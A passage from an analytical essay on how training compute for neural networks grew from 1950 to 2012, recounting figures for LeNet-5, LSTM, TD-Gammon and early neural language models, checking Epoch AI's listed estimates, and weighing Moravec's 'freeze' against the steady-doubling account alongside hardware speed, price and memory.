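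That is more than seven times the arithmetic of the 1989 zip-code network, which had a hundred times as many weights. Each step of a sequence requires a full forward and backward pass, so one long sequence takes as much work as a thousand separate examples but provides only one correct answer to learn from. The largest run in the article, by the same rule, trained a network with 6,064 weights to remember a symbol across 1,000 steps of random distraction. It needed 49,000 sequences, or about 1.8 × 10^12 operations.

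The database lists 3.2 × 10^13 operations for LSTM, 18 times as many as this largest run. The figure seems to come from a different and much easier task, with sequences of about 100 steps. The LSTM network for that task had 10,504 weights and succeeded after 5,040 sequences, which takes 3.2 × 10^10 operations, a thousandth of the listed figure. Either someone added three zeros, or the estimate is for the older methods that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried on the same task. Two of those three methods had still failed after 5 million sequences, and replacing 5,040 with 5 million in the calculation also gives 3.2 × 10^13.

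With the correction, LSTM is no longer an outlier. Its largest run took a little less compute than LeNet-5, and the experiment the database entry is based on took about half as much as the zip-code network.

### LeNet-5

LeNet-5, described in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), succeeded the zip-code network. It kept the convolutional design but was larger and had subsampling layers between the convolutions. Each subsampling unit averages a 2 by 2 block of the previous map, multiplies the average by a trained weight and adds a bias. This halves the map's width and height and, like the C-cells in Fukushima's Neocognitron, makes the exact position of a feature matter less.

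| Layer | Maps | Units | Connections per unit | Connections | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 6 of 28 × 28 | 4,704 | 26 | 122,304 | 156 |
| Subsampling 1 | 6 of 14 × 14 | 1,176 | 5 | 5,880 | 12 |
| Convolution 2 | 16 of 10 × 10 | 1,600 | 76 to 151 | 151,600 | 1,516 |
| Subsampling 2 | 16 of 5 × 5 | 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 32 |
| Convolution 3 | 120 of 1 × 1 | 120 | 401 | 48,120 | 48,120 |
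| Fully connected | – | 84 | 121 | 10,164 | 10,164 |
| Output | – | 10 | 84 | 840 | Fixed |
| Total | | 8,094 | | 340,908 | 60,000 |

LeNet-5's input is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, although no digit is larger than 20 by 20. The wide border lets the end of a stroke fall in the middle of the area that a high-level unit covers. Each output unit compares the 84 values from the layer below with a fixed pattern, a stylised drawing of one digit on a 7 by 12 grid. The network outputs the digit whose drawing is the closest match.

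In the second convolution, each map takes input from three, four or all six of the maps in the previous layer. Connecting every map to all six would have added 90,000 connections, about a quarter of the network's total. LeCun and colleagues left them out partly to limit the arithmetic, but mainly so that different maps would have to learn different features.

The third convolution has 80 per cent of the weights but only 14 per cent of the connections. The first has only 156 weights, which account for more than a third of the connections. An estimate of compute based on the number of weights would therefore be almost six times too low.

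LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on the 60,000 images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that they had assembled, and went through it 20 times:

6 × 340,908 connections × 60,000 images × 20 passes = 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP

LeCun and colleagues gave the total number of connections as 345,308, because they counted 156,000 in the second convolution instead of 151,600 (1,516 weights at 100 positions). The error changes the result by about 1 per cent. The database's figure for training compute, 2.8 × 10^12, is 14 per cent higher than the total calculated from the connection count. LeCun and colleagues also wrote that a rival method, with 650,000 multiply-adds per digit, needed about 60 per cent more computation than LeNet-5. That implies about 406,000 multiply-adds for LeNet-5 and a training total of 2.9 × 10^12. These estimates agree very well for a network of the 1990s.

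The error rate on 10,000 new digits settled at 0.95 per cent after about ten passes, so half of the compute brought no visible gain. Adding distorted copies of the images lowered it to 0.8 per cent. The comparison with other networks that LeCun and colleagues trained on the same digits is more telling than the error rate alone:

| Network | Connections | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 7,850 | 12% |
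| One hidden layer of 300 units | 238,510 | 4.7% |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 795,010 | 4.5% |
| LeNet-1 | About 100,000 | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | About 260,000 | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 340,908 | 0.95% |

The network with 1,000 hidden units needed more than twice the arithmetic of LeNet-5 for each digit and made almost five times as many mistakes. Among the convolutional networks, though, each larger version made fewer mistakes. LeCun and colleagues had sized LeNet-1 for an earlier, smaller collection of digits, and built the later versions because the new collection could support a bigger network.

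Training LeNet-5 took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor, a MIPS R10000 in a Silicon Graphics server. The processor averaged about 11 million FLOP/s, only 3 per cent of its peak of 400 million. This low utilisation isn't surprising, because the network's layers were small and the group used a general toolkit written in its own dialect of Lisp. An estimate based only on the machine and the running time, assuming 17 per cent utilisation, would be 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP, six times too high.

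The zip-code network had also taken three days to train in 1989. In 1998, LeCun's group did 38 times as much arithmetic in the same time because its computer was about 45 times faster. LeCun and colleagues wrote that nobody considered a network like LeNet-5 in 1989 because it would have needed several weeks of training and more data than existed. At the speed of the 1989 run, training LeNet-5 would have taken 16 weeks.

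### Reading cheques

NCR, which made cash machines and other banking equipment, built LeNet-5 into cheque readers used by banks across the United States. LeCun and colleagues put the volume at several million cheques a day in one passage and at millions a month in another. At either rate, the network soon used more operations to read cheques than it had used in training. Reading one digit takes a single forward pass of about 680,000 operations, and the whole training run took about as many operations as reading 3.6 million digits. A million cheques with five digits each would exceed that.

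The compute needed to recognise each digit affected which methods were worth using. Support vector machines, a newer technique that classifies an image by comparing it with selected training examples, came close to LeNet-5's accuracy, but in their ordinary form they needed about 14 million multiply-adds per digit, some 40 times as many as LeNet-5. LeCun and colleagues pointed out that training time matters somewhat to the designer but hardly at all to the customer, who would gladly accept longer training for slightly better accuracy. A bank reading millions of cheques could have justified far more than three days of training, but the group had little reason to use more because the test error had stopped falling.

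### Why TD-Gammon took more compute than LeNet-5

Training TD-Gammon 1.0 took about seven times as much compute as training LeNet-5, although TD-Gammon came years earlier and had one-fourteenth as many connections. The difference came from the number of training examples. TD-Gammon was trained on 16.5 million positions, and LeNet-5 on 1.2 million presentations of images. LeNet-5 needed more compute per example, at 2.0 million operations for each image, compared with 1.1 million for each position in TD-Gammon, nearly all of them for scoring possible moves.

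TD-Gammon used more training compute than LeNet-5 because it had a larger supply of examples. Every new game gave Tesauro's network positions it hadn't seen, and nobody had to label them, so he could keep training for as long as he had a workstation available. LeCun's group had 60,000 labelled digits, and after ten passes LeNet-5 had learned nearly all it could from them. Tesauro was also willing to wait at least ten times as long for his result, though on a slower machine.

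### The first neural language model

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. In the 1990s, most relied on counting. A trigram model counts how often each word follows each pair of words, which takes one pass through the training text and very little arithmetic. If a sequence doesn't appear in that text, the model can only fall back on its counts for shorter sequences.

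Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on LeNet-5, and his colleagues at the University of Montreal tried a neural network instead. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, gave every word in the vocabulary a list of trained numbers, so that words with similar uses could end up with similar lists. The network joins the lists for the last few words, passes them through a hidden layer and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities by the formula

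probability of a word = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all words)

This last step takes a lot of computation because the sum requires the scores of all the words, even to find the probability of one. In the backward step, training should raise the score of the word that came next and lower every other score in proportion to its probability, so each example changes the weights of every output unit.

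The group's longer article of 2003 includes a network for news stories from the Associated Press. It had a vocabulary of 17,964 words and used the previous five words, with 100 numbers for each, and 60 hidden units. The output units also had direct connections to the 500 inputs:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | 60 × (500 + 1) | 30,060 |
| Output layer | 17,964 × (500 + 60 + 1) | 10,077,804 |

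The output layer accounts for 99.7 per cent of the computation. With ten outputs, as in LeNet-5, the same network would have had fewer than 36,000 connections. In 1994, Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil in Munich had trained a text predictor that avoided most of this computation. It predicted the next character rather than the next word, so it had to choose among fewer than a hundred options. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.9 × 10^13 FLOP.

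The news text had 14 million words, and the Montreal group could afford only five passes:

6 × 10.1 million connections × 14 million words × 5 passes = 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP

Those five passes took three weeks on 40 Athlon processors running at 1.2 GHz. Each processor handled about 450 words of the vocabulary. It computed their scores, exchanged sums with the other processors and updated its own share of the weights, so the part of the network that required the most computation was also easy to divide. Each processor averaged 58 million FLOP/s, or one operation about every 20 clock cycles. LeNet-5's processor would have needed almost twelve years to do the same training at the speed it had reached.

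The database gives 1.7 × 10^15 operations for this run, which matches 2 operations for each of the network's 11.9 million weights, times 14 million words and five passes. This apparently leaves out the backward steps. The estimate for a smaller experiment in the same article, on the 800,000 training words of the Brown corpus, seems to leave them out too. But it also counts direct connections that the best Brown network didn't have, and the two errors nearly cancel. The database gives 1.3 × 10^14 for that experiment, and a recount gives 1.6 × 10^14.

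The 2000 paper has the highest figure of the three, 6.3 × 10^15. Its larger text was the French record of the Canadian parliament, with 32 million training words and a vocabulary of 30,959. Training a network with 100 connections to each output unit for about ten passes over this text would take about that much compute, so the figure is plausible. It is more than 300 times the highest reliable figure in the database from before 2000.

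Language modellers measure results by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word, so lower is better. On the Brown corpus, the neural model reached 252 and the best counting model 312. On the news text, which had 17 times as many training words, the figures were 109 and 117. The neural model's lead was smaller where the counting model had more training text. For most users at the time, three weeks on 40 processors was a lot of computing for that improvement.

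### The decade's systems compared

In the table, a dash means that no figure is available. The examples include repeated passes.

| System | Year | Weights | Examples | Recount (FLOP) | Listed figure (FLOP) | Machine | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | 1992 | 25,000 | 16.5 million positions | 1.8 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 | IBM RS/6000 | Over 30 |
| LSTM, 100-step task | 1997 | 10,504 | 5,040 sequences | 3.2 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^13 | – | – |
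| LSTM, 1,000-step task | 1997 | 6,064 | 49,000 sequences | 1.8 × 10^12 | – | – | – |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 60,000 | 1.2 million images | 2.5 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | One 200 MHz R10000 | 2 to 3 |
| Neural language model, French parliament | 2000 | – | About 320 million words, if ten passes | – | 6.3 × 10^15 | – | – |
| Neural language model, Brown corpus | 2003 | 2.2 million | 16 million words | 1.6 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^14 | – | – |
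| Neural language model, news | 2003 | 11.9 million | 70 million words | 4.2 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 40 Athlons at 1.2 GHz | 21 |

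## Steady doubling or a long plateau: how compute grew from 1950 to 2012

According to the usual account, training compute doubled about every two years before 2012. This matches the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles in about that time. According to a rival account from the 1990s, AI researchers worked with the same computing power from 1960 to 1990. The two accounts contradict each other for most of those three decades.

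### The two-year doubling

A 2019 addendum to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) added about ten older systems to a chart that had started with AlexNet. OpenAI found that training compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. It thought the likely causes were limits on how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments. It also concluded that AI winters, the periods when funding and interest collapsed, had little effect on training compute.

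The conclusion about AI winters has little evidence behind it. The chart has no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, so it doesn't cover the 1970s, when the first AI winter occurred. Those two points fit steady growth as well as they fit decades of no growth followed by a jump. In Epoch AI's table, compute grew 39-fold between the two systems, an average of one doubling every five years. The second AI winter, around 1990, mainly affected expert systems, which were programs built from hand-written rules. OpenAI left these out because it was counting only training compute. The compute used to train neural networks rose quickly in those years.

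Sevilla and colleagues had more data, with 19 systems from 1952 to 2010. Each system had to include learning, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example for having more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in a well-known product. They dropped systems whose compute was far below that of others published within 18 months, which removed 5 of the 123 in their full dataset.

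They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each system's compute:

log₁₀(compute) = starting value + slope × years

Doubling the compute adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm, so the doubling time is 0.301 divided by the slope. A slope of 0.17 per year gives a doubling time of 1.77 years, or about 21.2 months, close to the reported 21.3 months.

To estimate the margin of error, they drew 19 systems at random from the 19, with repeats allowed, multiplied each compute figure by a random number between ½ and 2, and fitted the line again. They did this 1,000 times, and the doubling time fell between 17 and 29 months in 95 per cent of the trials. The line accounts for 77 per cent of the variation in the logarithms (an R-squared of 0.77). A separate fit to the ten systems that set a new record for compute gave a doubling time of 19.9 months.

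Because the data span about ten orders of magnitude, the trend line can have an R-squared of 0.77 and still miss individual systems badly. It rises from about 3 × 10^4 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10^14 in 2010. In 1960 it is at roughly 7 × 10^5, a thousandth of the figure listed for that year's perceptron. In 1986 it is at 2 × 10^10, about 35 times the figure for the best-known backpropagation experiment. The line is far too low in 1960 and far too high in 1986, as it would be if the largest runs had not grown at all in between.

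### Moravec's freeze

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that AI had spent thirty of its first fifty years marking time. By his estimate, general computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. He supported this with a list of the machines that AI laboratories used:

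| Period | Typical machine | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS | Like a supercomputer of 1998 |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS | A few million dollars for a medium-scale machine |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Just under 1 MIPS | – |
| Early 1980s | VAX | 1 MIPS | $100,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | About 1 MIPS | $10,000 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | 1 MIPS | $1,000 |

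As hardware improved, AI researchers bought cheaper computers rather than faster ones, because budgets were shrinking and the number of research groups was growing. Each group's new computer was about as fast as its last. Once a 1-MIPS machine cost only $1,000, groups had no reason to buy a slower one, and the computing power available to each program began to rise. Moravec put it at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, so it doubled about once a year.

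Moravec's figure for general computing power implies a doubling every 21.7 months, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues later found for training compute. By their account, learning systems kept pace with computers in general, whereas Moravec held that AI fell behind by a factor of 100,000 before it began to catch up.

The list is rough and overstates the speed of the 704, which managed at most 12,000 floating-point additions per second, about a tenth of what NETtalk's program achieved on a VAX. Even a tenfold gain in 27 years is very slow, with a doubling every eight years. In *The big freeze*, a chart of the same machines, Moravec (1998) also marked computer chess as the visible exception, because its prestige attracted computer companies and their best hardware. These chess programs relied on search, so they used their computing power for playing rather than training.

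### Hanson's objections

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace of AI research. If it was the typical researcher's, the field could speed up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it was the best-equipped researcher's, Moravec still needed to show what the fastest machine used in AI had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson believed that some groups had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

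He also doubted that computer speed was what limited progress. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision, speech and handwriting recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed fast machines. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them much.

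Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers, and that the Connection Machine had disappointed those who tried it. In 1992 he rewrote one of his robot programs half a dozen ways for a 4,096-processor model and never got more than about 40 MIPS, no more than two of his desktop workstations could deliver. Giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would have made their computing 100 times faster and put them about seven years ahead, but he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90 per cent. On the second objection, he said the researchers had misjudged their own problems. They had copied the conscious surface of human thought, while most of intelligence was unconscious and needed enormous amounts of computation and knowledge.

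Hanson pointed out that even after a 90 per cent cut, the few favoured researchers would have had faster machines than before, so by Moravec's logic the field should still have gained. Moravec then admitted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. He sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations get computers fast enough for human-level AI in year 20, and ten researchers with supercomputers get them in year 14. He doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, because discoveries depend partly on luck and a large field gets more chances. Hanson answered that the model needed a formula for how discoveries depend on the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Neither had one, so the argument ended there.

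The compute figures can partly settle whether training compute doubled steadily or plateaued. A record of the largest training runs shows what the best-equipped researchers did with learning systems, regardless of how much compute the typical researcher had.

### The largest runs, period by period

For two systems, the doubling time follows from the growth between them:

doubling time = months between them ÷ log₂(growth)

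The perceptron of March 1960 and AlexNet of September 2012 are 630 months apart, and compute grew 650 million-fold, or 29.3 doublings. That gives 21.5 months, in close agreement with the standard account. The periods in between look very different. The table uses the figures listed by Epoch AI:

| Period | First system (FLOP) | Last system (FLOP) | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1986 | Perceptron, 7.2 × 10^8 | Backpropagation, 6.7 × 10^8 | None | – |
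| 1986 to 1992 | Backpropagation, 6.7 × 10^8 | TD-Gammon, 1.8 × 10^13 | 27,000-fold | 4.6 months |
| 1992 to 2000 | TD-Gammon, 1.8 × 10^13 | Neural language model, 6.3 × 10^15 | 350-fold | 12 months |
| 1992 to 2000, without the language model | TD-Gammon, 1.8 × 10^13 | Digit network, 5.2 × 10^13 | 3-fold | 5.6 years |
| 2000 to 2012 | Neural language model, 6.3 × 10^15 | AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 | 75-fold | 23 months |
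| 2000 to 2012, without the language model | Digit network, 5.2 × 10^13 | AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 | 9,000-fold | 11 months |

For 27 years after the 1960 perceptron, no system in the table used more compute to train. This plateau is longer and flatter than the two-year doubling allows, which supports Moravec against Hanson's first objection, at least for learning systems. The largest listed runs did not grow, so the best-equipped researchers were not increasing their lead in compute over the rest.

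The plateau ended in 1987, three years before Moravec says the freeze ended. NETtalk used 42 times as much compute as the backpropagation experiment published eight months earlier. NETtalk ran on a VAX, one of Moravec's 1-MIPS machines, so the increase came mainly from running the computer for days.

Longer runs also explain most of the growth up to 1992. The computation listed for the 1986 experiment would have taken a little over an hour and a half on a computer like NETtalk's. TD-Gammon trained for a month, about 450 times as long, on a workstation that did arithmetic about 60 times as fast. Multiplying these two factors gives roughly the growth in the table. Run length can increase this much only once, because few researchers will wait years for a result.

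Slow machines therefore can't explain the plateau by themselves. At the speed NETtalk's program reached, a VAX could have done 3 × 10^11 operations in a month, more than 400 times the figure for the 1960 perceptron. Even a 704 could have done 3 × 10^10 in an uninterrupted month. The lack of growth in computing speed limited the size of training runs, but for most of those years the known runs were far below that limit. This partly supports Hanson's second objection, although a shortage of ideas or examples could have held the runs back as easily as a shortage of knowledge in his sense.

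### The 2000 language model and two rivals to AlexNet

The growth rate after 1992 depends heavily on whether Bengio's neural language model is included. If it is, the compute used in the largest training run doubled every year until 2000; otherwise, compute barely grew in the 1990s and the growth came in the following decade. The model's compute figure is plausible, so it can't simply be discarded as an error, but very few groups at the time would have trained one network for weeks on 40 processors.

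Including the language model matters less over a longer period. From 1986 to 2000, the doubling time is 7 months with it and 10 or 11 months without it. Either way, once compute began to grow, it grew much faster than Moore's law.

The experiments in the 1997 LSTM article needed far less compute than the 3.2 × 10^13 given for them, which would otherwise be a record. Without that figure, the largest run before 2000 is Schmidhuber and Heil's 1994 text predictor, at 1.9 × 10^13. That is hardly more than TD-Gammon used, so the record barely rose from 1992 until the language model.

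Epoch AI lists two training runs from 2007 that were larger than AlexNet's, both for Google language models, at 7.7 × 10^17 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. These models were built by counting word sequences in huge collections of text and contained no neural network. Divided among the 400 and 1,500 processors used, the figures come to about two days and one day of work at 11 billion FLOP/s, so they were probably estimated from machine time rather than by counting arithmetic operations. If the figures are accurate, the record for training compute doubled every 10 months from 2000 to 2007 and then did not rise until 2013. AlexNet is a reasonable end point for neural networks, though a network published two months earlier has a slightly higher figure, 6.0 × 10^17.

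### One line through two periods

Comparing only the largest runs makes the result depend on a few systems. Fitting a line to all of them, as Sevilla and colleagues did, uses more of the data. Epoch AI's table now has compute figures for 62 systems published before 2010, three times as many as they had. The same kind of fit, without their filter for low outliers, gives:

| Systems in the fit | Number | Doubling time |
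|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 2009, all | 62 | 20.5 months |
| 1950 to 2009, without Theseus and ADALINE | 60 | 22 months |
| 1950 to 1986, all | 15 | 3.0 years |
| 1950 to 1986, without Theseus | 14 | 5.2 years |
| 1950 to 1986, without Theseus and ADALINE | 13 | 7.8 years |
| 1950 to 1986, without Theseus, ADALINE and the Mark I | 12 | 12.7 years |
| 1987 to 2009, all | 47 | 15 months |

The single trend line from 1950 to 2009 agrees with the published result, so the larger table confirms the average growth rate. But that average combines a period of very slow growth with one of fast growth, and compute rarely grew at the average rate.

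Theseus and ADALINE lower the left end of the trend line, which makes it steeper. Their effect is small over the whole period, because dozens of later systems also determine the slope, but they account for most of the apparent growth up to 1986. The move from Theseus's relays and ADALINE's hand-turned knobs to a program on an IBM 704 was a change in the kind of machine, and it was complete by 1960.

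One reason to leave out Theseus, ADALINE and the Mark I is that all three were special-purpose devices whose hardware did the learning. Leaving them out only because they are the lowest early points would be unfair. The remaining systems were mostly programs, and their compute doubled only every 12.7 years.

For the 15 systems in the early period, the 95 per cent interval for the doubling time runs from about 19 months to 27 years, so the data fit the two-year doubling and a near-plateau equally well. Without Theseus and ADALINE, the fastest doubling time in the interval is about three years, and the interval also includes no growth at all. The case for steady doubling before 1986 therefore depends on those two systems.

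### Errors and missing systems

Errors in the individual estimates are unlikely to have created the plateau. At a doubling every 21.3 months, compute would have grown 31,000-fold between the 1960 perceptron and the 1986 backpropagation experiment. If the perceptron figure were ten times too high and the 1986 figure ten times too low, correcting both would still give only 93-fold growth, or one doubling every four years. A more likely correction is to count only the perceptron's arithmetic, not its machine time, which makes the growth about fourfold.

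Such errors also have little effect on the slope of the long fits, because they go in both directions and are spread over six decades. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that most of their estimates were right within a factor of two, which was too optimistic for this period, since the listed figure for the zip-code network is 23 times too high. But using the recounted figures for that network, LSTM's largest run and the 2003 news model leaves the doubling time for all 62 systems at 20.5 months.

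Missing systems are a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which explains what enters the database, calls coverage before 2010 "quite sparse", with 215 models against 3,306 from later years. The early entries come mainly from textbooks and reviews. Textbook writers choose systems for their ideas, and the 1986 network is famous for its learning method, so a larger but less original run from the 1970s could easily have gone unrecorded. Only three systems in the table have compute figures between the end of 1966 and the summer of 1986.

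For training compute to double every 21.3 months from 1960, someone would have had to train a system with about 2 × 10^13 operations by 1986. This would have taken almost six years on NETtalk's VAX, so it would have required a much faster computer. Moravec named two fields with access to the largest machines, satellite image analysis for intelligence agencies and seismic oil exploration, and noted that both kept their work secret. A learning system of that size may have existed in one of them, but an overlooked run this large in published research is unlikely.

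Selection can also distort the slope for later years. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to add more small experiments from recent decades than from distant ones, because old minor papers are harder to find. Those additions would lower the right end of the line and slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010.

### Growth since 2010

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, about four times as fast as before. They could not date the change exactly, and starting the new period in 2012 made almost no difference. OpenAI had earlier found a doubling time of 3.4 months for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, but its data covered only about 15 systems.

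Later estimates differ mainly in which systems they include:

| Systems | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Ten largest models at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Notable models, later update | From 2010 | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| Largest language models | From 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

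The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, the third from a fit by Epoch AI to 428 models, and the last from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026. The early record doesn't look like the smooth long-run acceleration that the 2024 analysis raised as a possibility. The largest runs did not grow for a quarter of a century, then grew as fast from 1986 to 1992 as they do now.

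Modern growth has lasted much longer than that burst and started from far larger runs. At fivefold a year, training compute grows in under 13 years by the same factor as it did in the 52 years between the perceptron and AlexNet.

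## The machines: speed, price and access

AlexNet took about 170,000 times as much compute to train as LeNet-5, based on the figures in Epoch AI's table. Counting compute the same way for both networks gives a ratio of 198,000. Both were convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, so the comparison shows fairly directly what 14 years of new hardware made possible.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) | Ratio |
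|---|---|---|---|
| Connections used per image | 340,908 | 750 million | 2,200 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million | 20 |
| Passes | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Days of training | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Processors | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Peak speed of each (FLOP/s) | 4.0 × 10^8 | 1.58 × 10^12 | 3,950 |
| Utilisation | 2.8% | 32% | 11 |

The first three ratios multiply to 198,000, and so do the last four. AlexNet took only about twice as long to train as the LeCun group's network, so the remaining factor of 90,000 came from more operations per second.

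Most of that factor came from the peak speed of a single processor. The R10000 processor used for LeNet-5 ran at 200 MHz and could do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The GTX 580, the graphics card used for AlexNet, had 512 arithmetic units running at 1,544 MHz, each of which could also do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. The 512 units and the 7.7 times faster clock together made its peak speed about 3,950 times higher. If speed had doubled every two years, it would have risen only about 120-fold between the two networks.

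The software also made better use of the hardware. AlexNet's operation count implies that training ran at 32 per cent of the graphics cards' peak speed, close to the one-third that OpenAI assumed for such processors. Its large layers kept the arithmetic units busy, and Alex Krizhevsky, one of its makers, had written his own convolution code for the cards. AlexNet would have taken about 1,350 years to train on LeNet-5's processor at the speed LeNet-5 reached, or 39 years at that processor's peak speed.

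### What researchers could buy

The table lists machines typical of each period. The prices, memory sizes and MIPS ratings of the first four come from the appendix to Moravec's essay. The last column gives the speed that a known training run reached.

| Machine | Year | Price | Memory | Rated speed | Speed in training (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1955 | $2 million | 37 kilobytes | 0.054 MIPS | 2,000 |
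| PDP-10 | 1968 | $500,000 | 590 kilobytes | 0.66 MIPS | – |
| VAX-11/780 | 1977 | $200,000 | 8 megabytes | 1 MIPS | 120,000 |
| Sun-4 | 1987 | $10,000 | 16 megabytes | 1.9 MIPS | 250,000 |
| Silicon Graphics server, one R10000 | 1996 | – | – | 4.0 × 10^8 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^7 |
| GTX 580 graphics card | 2010 | About $500 | 3 gigabytes | 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 5.1 × 10^11 |

The Sun-4 price is for a typical machine, and the model that LeCun's group used in 1989 may have cost more.

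The Sun-4 was 35 times as fast as the 704 and, after adjusting for inflation, cost one 750th as much, so a dollar bought 26,000 times as much computing speed.

Prices and budgets fell together during Moravec's 1-MIPS plateau. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), AI researchers had $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The mid-1960s figure looks too high, because Moravec's own appendix lists the PDP-1 at $150,000 and the PDP-6 at $300,000, and he named these machines as typical of AI in the 1960s. The fall from the 1970s onwards fits the appendix better.

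The computer time for a single run was cheap. If each machine's purchase price is spread over five years of continuous use, the longest perceptron simulation used about $760 worth of an IBM 704, NETtalk about $310 worth of a VAX, the zip-code network $16 worth of a Sun, and AlexNet $3 worth of two graphics cards. These sums leave out electricity, staff, failed runs and the rest of AlexNet's computer. By this measure, the hardware cost of a run fell about 250-fold in the half century between the perceptron simulation and AlexNet, while the amount of arithmetic grew by a factor of hundreds of millions.

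Until the 1980s, a research group couldn't buy just $760 worth of computer. It had to own a machine that cost as much as a building or persuade an owner to share one. With workstations, a researcher could leave a program running for days without asking anyone. LeCun and colleagues gave three reasons why learning had begun to replace hand-designed methods. The first was low-cost machines with fast arithmetic units, and the others were large databases and better learning techniques.

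### Memory

A program that trains a network by backpropagation with momentum has to store three numbers per weight: the weight itself, its gradient and its previous change. At one word per number, a 704 with 8,192 words of memory could hold about 2,700 weights, even if the program and the training examples took no space. The zip-code network of 1989 had 9,760 weights, which would barely have fitted in the largest 704, with 32,768 words.

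Moravec observed that memory and speed had grown together throughout the history of computing, at roughly one megabyte for each MIPS. A computer with that ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory. He thought customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether the next dollar would do more good spent on speed or memory.

Training a network takes many thousands of runs through memory, so this balance suits neural networks badly. The table shows what would have happened if researchers had filled each machine with weights, used every weight once per example and trained at the speeds given earlier:

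| Machine | Weights that fit | Time per example | Examples in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 2,700 | 8 seconds | 320,000 |
| VAX-11/780 | 700,000 | 35 seconds | 74,000 |
| Sun-4 | 1.4 million | 34 seconds | 77,000 |

On the 704, memory was a tighter limit than time, since a network that filled the memory could still have been trained on several hundred thousand examples in a month. By the 1980s, researchers with ordinary computers ran out of time before memory, though Fukushima's computer was an exception. The VAX had room for 38 times as many weights as NETtalk, but a network of that size could have been trained on fewer than a third of NETtalk's 256,000 letters in a month.

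Memory again became the tighter limit on graphics cards, which were fast for their size. AlexNet was too big for one 3-gigabyte card, so its makers split it across two. They said the cards' memory and the training time they would tolerate were the main limits on its size.

The training examples take up space too. LeNet-5's 60,000 digits, cropped to 20 by 20 pixels, fill 24 megabytes, more than the main memory of the Sun-4 in the table. But a program needs only a few digits at a time, so it could have read them from disk or tape. On a 704, they would have filled about five reels of magnetic tape, and the machine would have had to read all five on every pass.

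### A month on the fastest computers

Neural network researchers never had the fastest machines of their day. The next table compares estimates of what those machines could have done in 30 days of uninterrupted work with the largest known neural network run up to that time.

| Period | Computer | Speed (FLOP/s) | Operations in 30 days | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | IBM 7090 | 10^5 | 2.6 × 10^11 | 360 |
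| 1990 | Typical supercomputer | 10^9 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 2,000 |
| Early 1990s | NEC SX-3/44R | 1.5 × 10^10 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 31,000 |
| 1997 | Fastest supercomputers | 10^12 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 140,000 |

The speeds for 1990 and 1997 are Moravec's round numbers. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 2001) lists the NEC figure, which is the measured speed for solving 1,000 equations with a carefully tuned program. The same report gives a peak of 2.7 billion FLOP/s for the eight-processor Cray Y-MP, so a billion FLOP/s is a reasonable working speed for a large computer of 1990.

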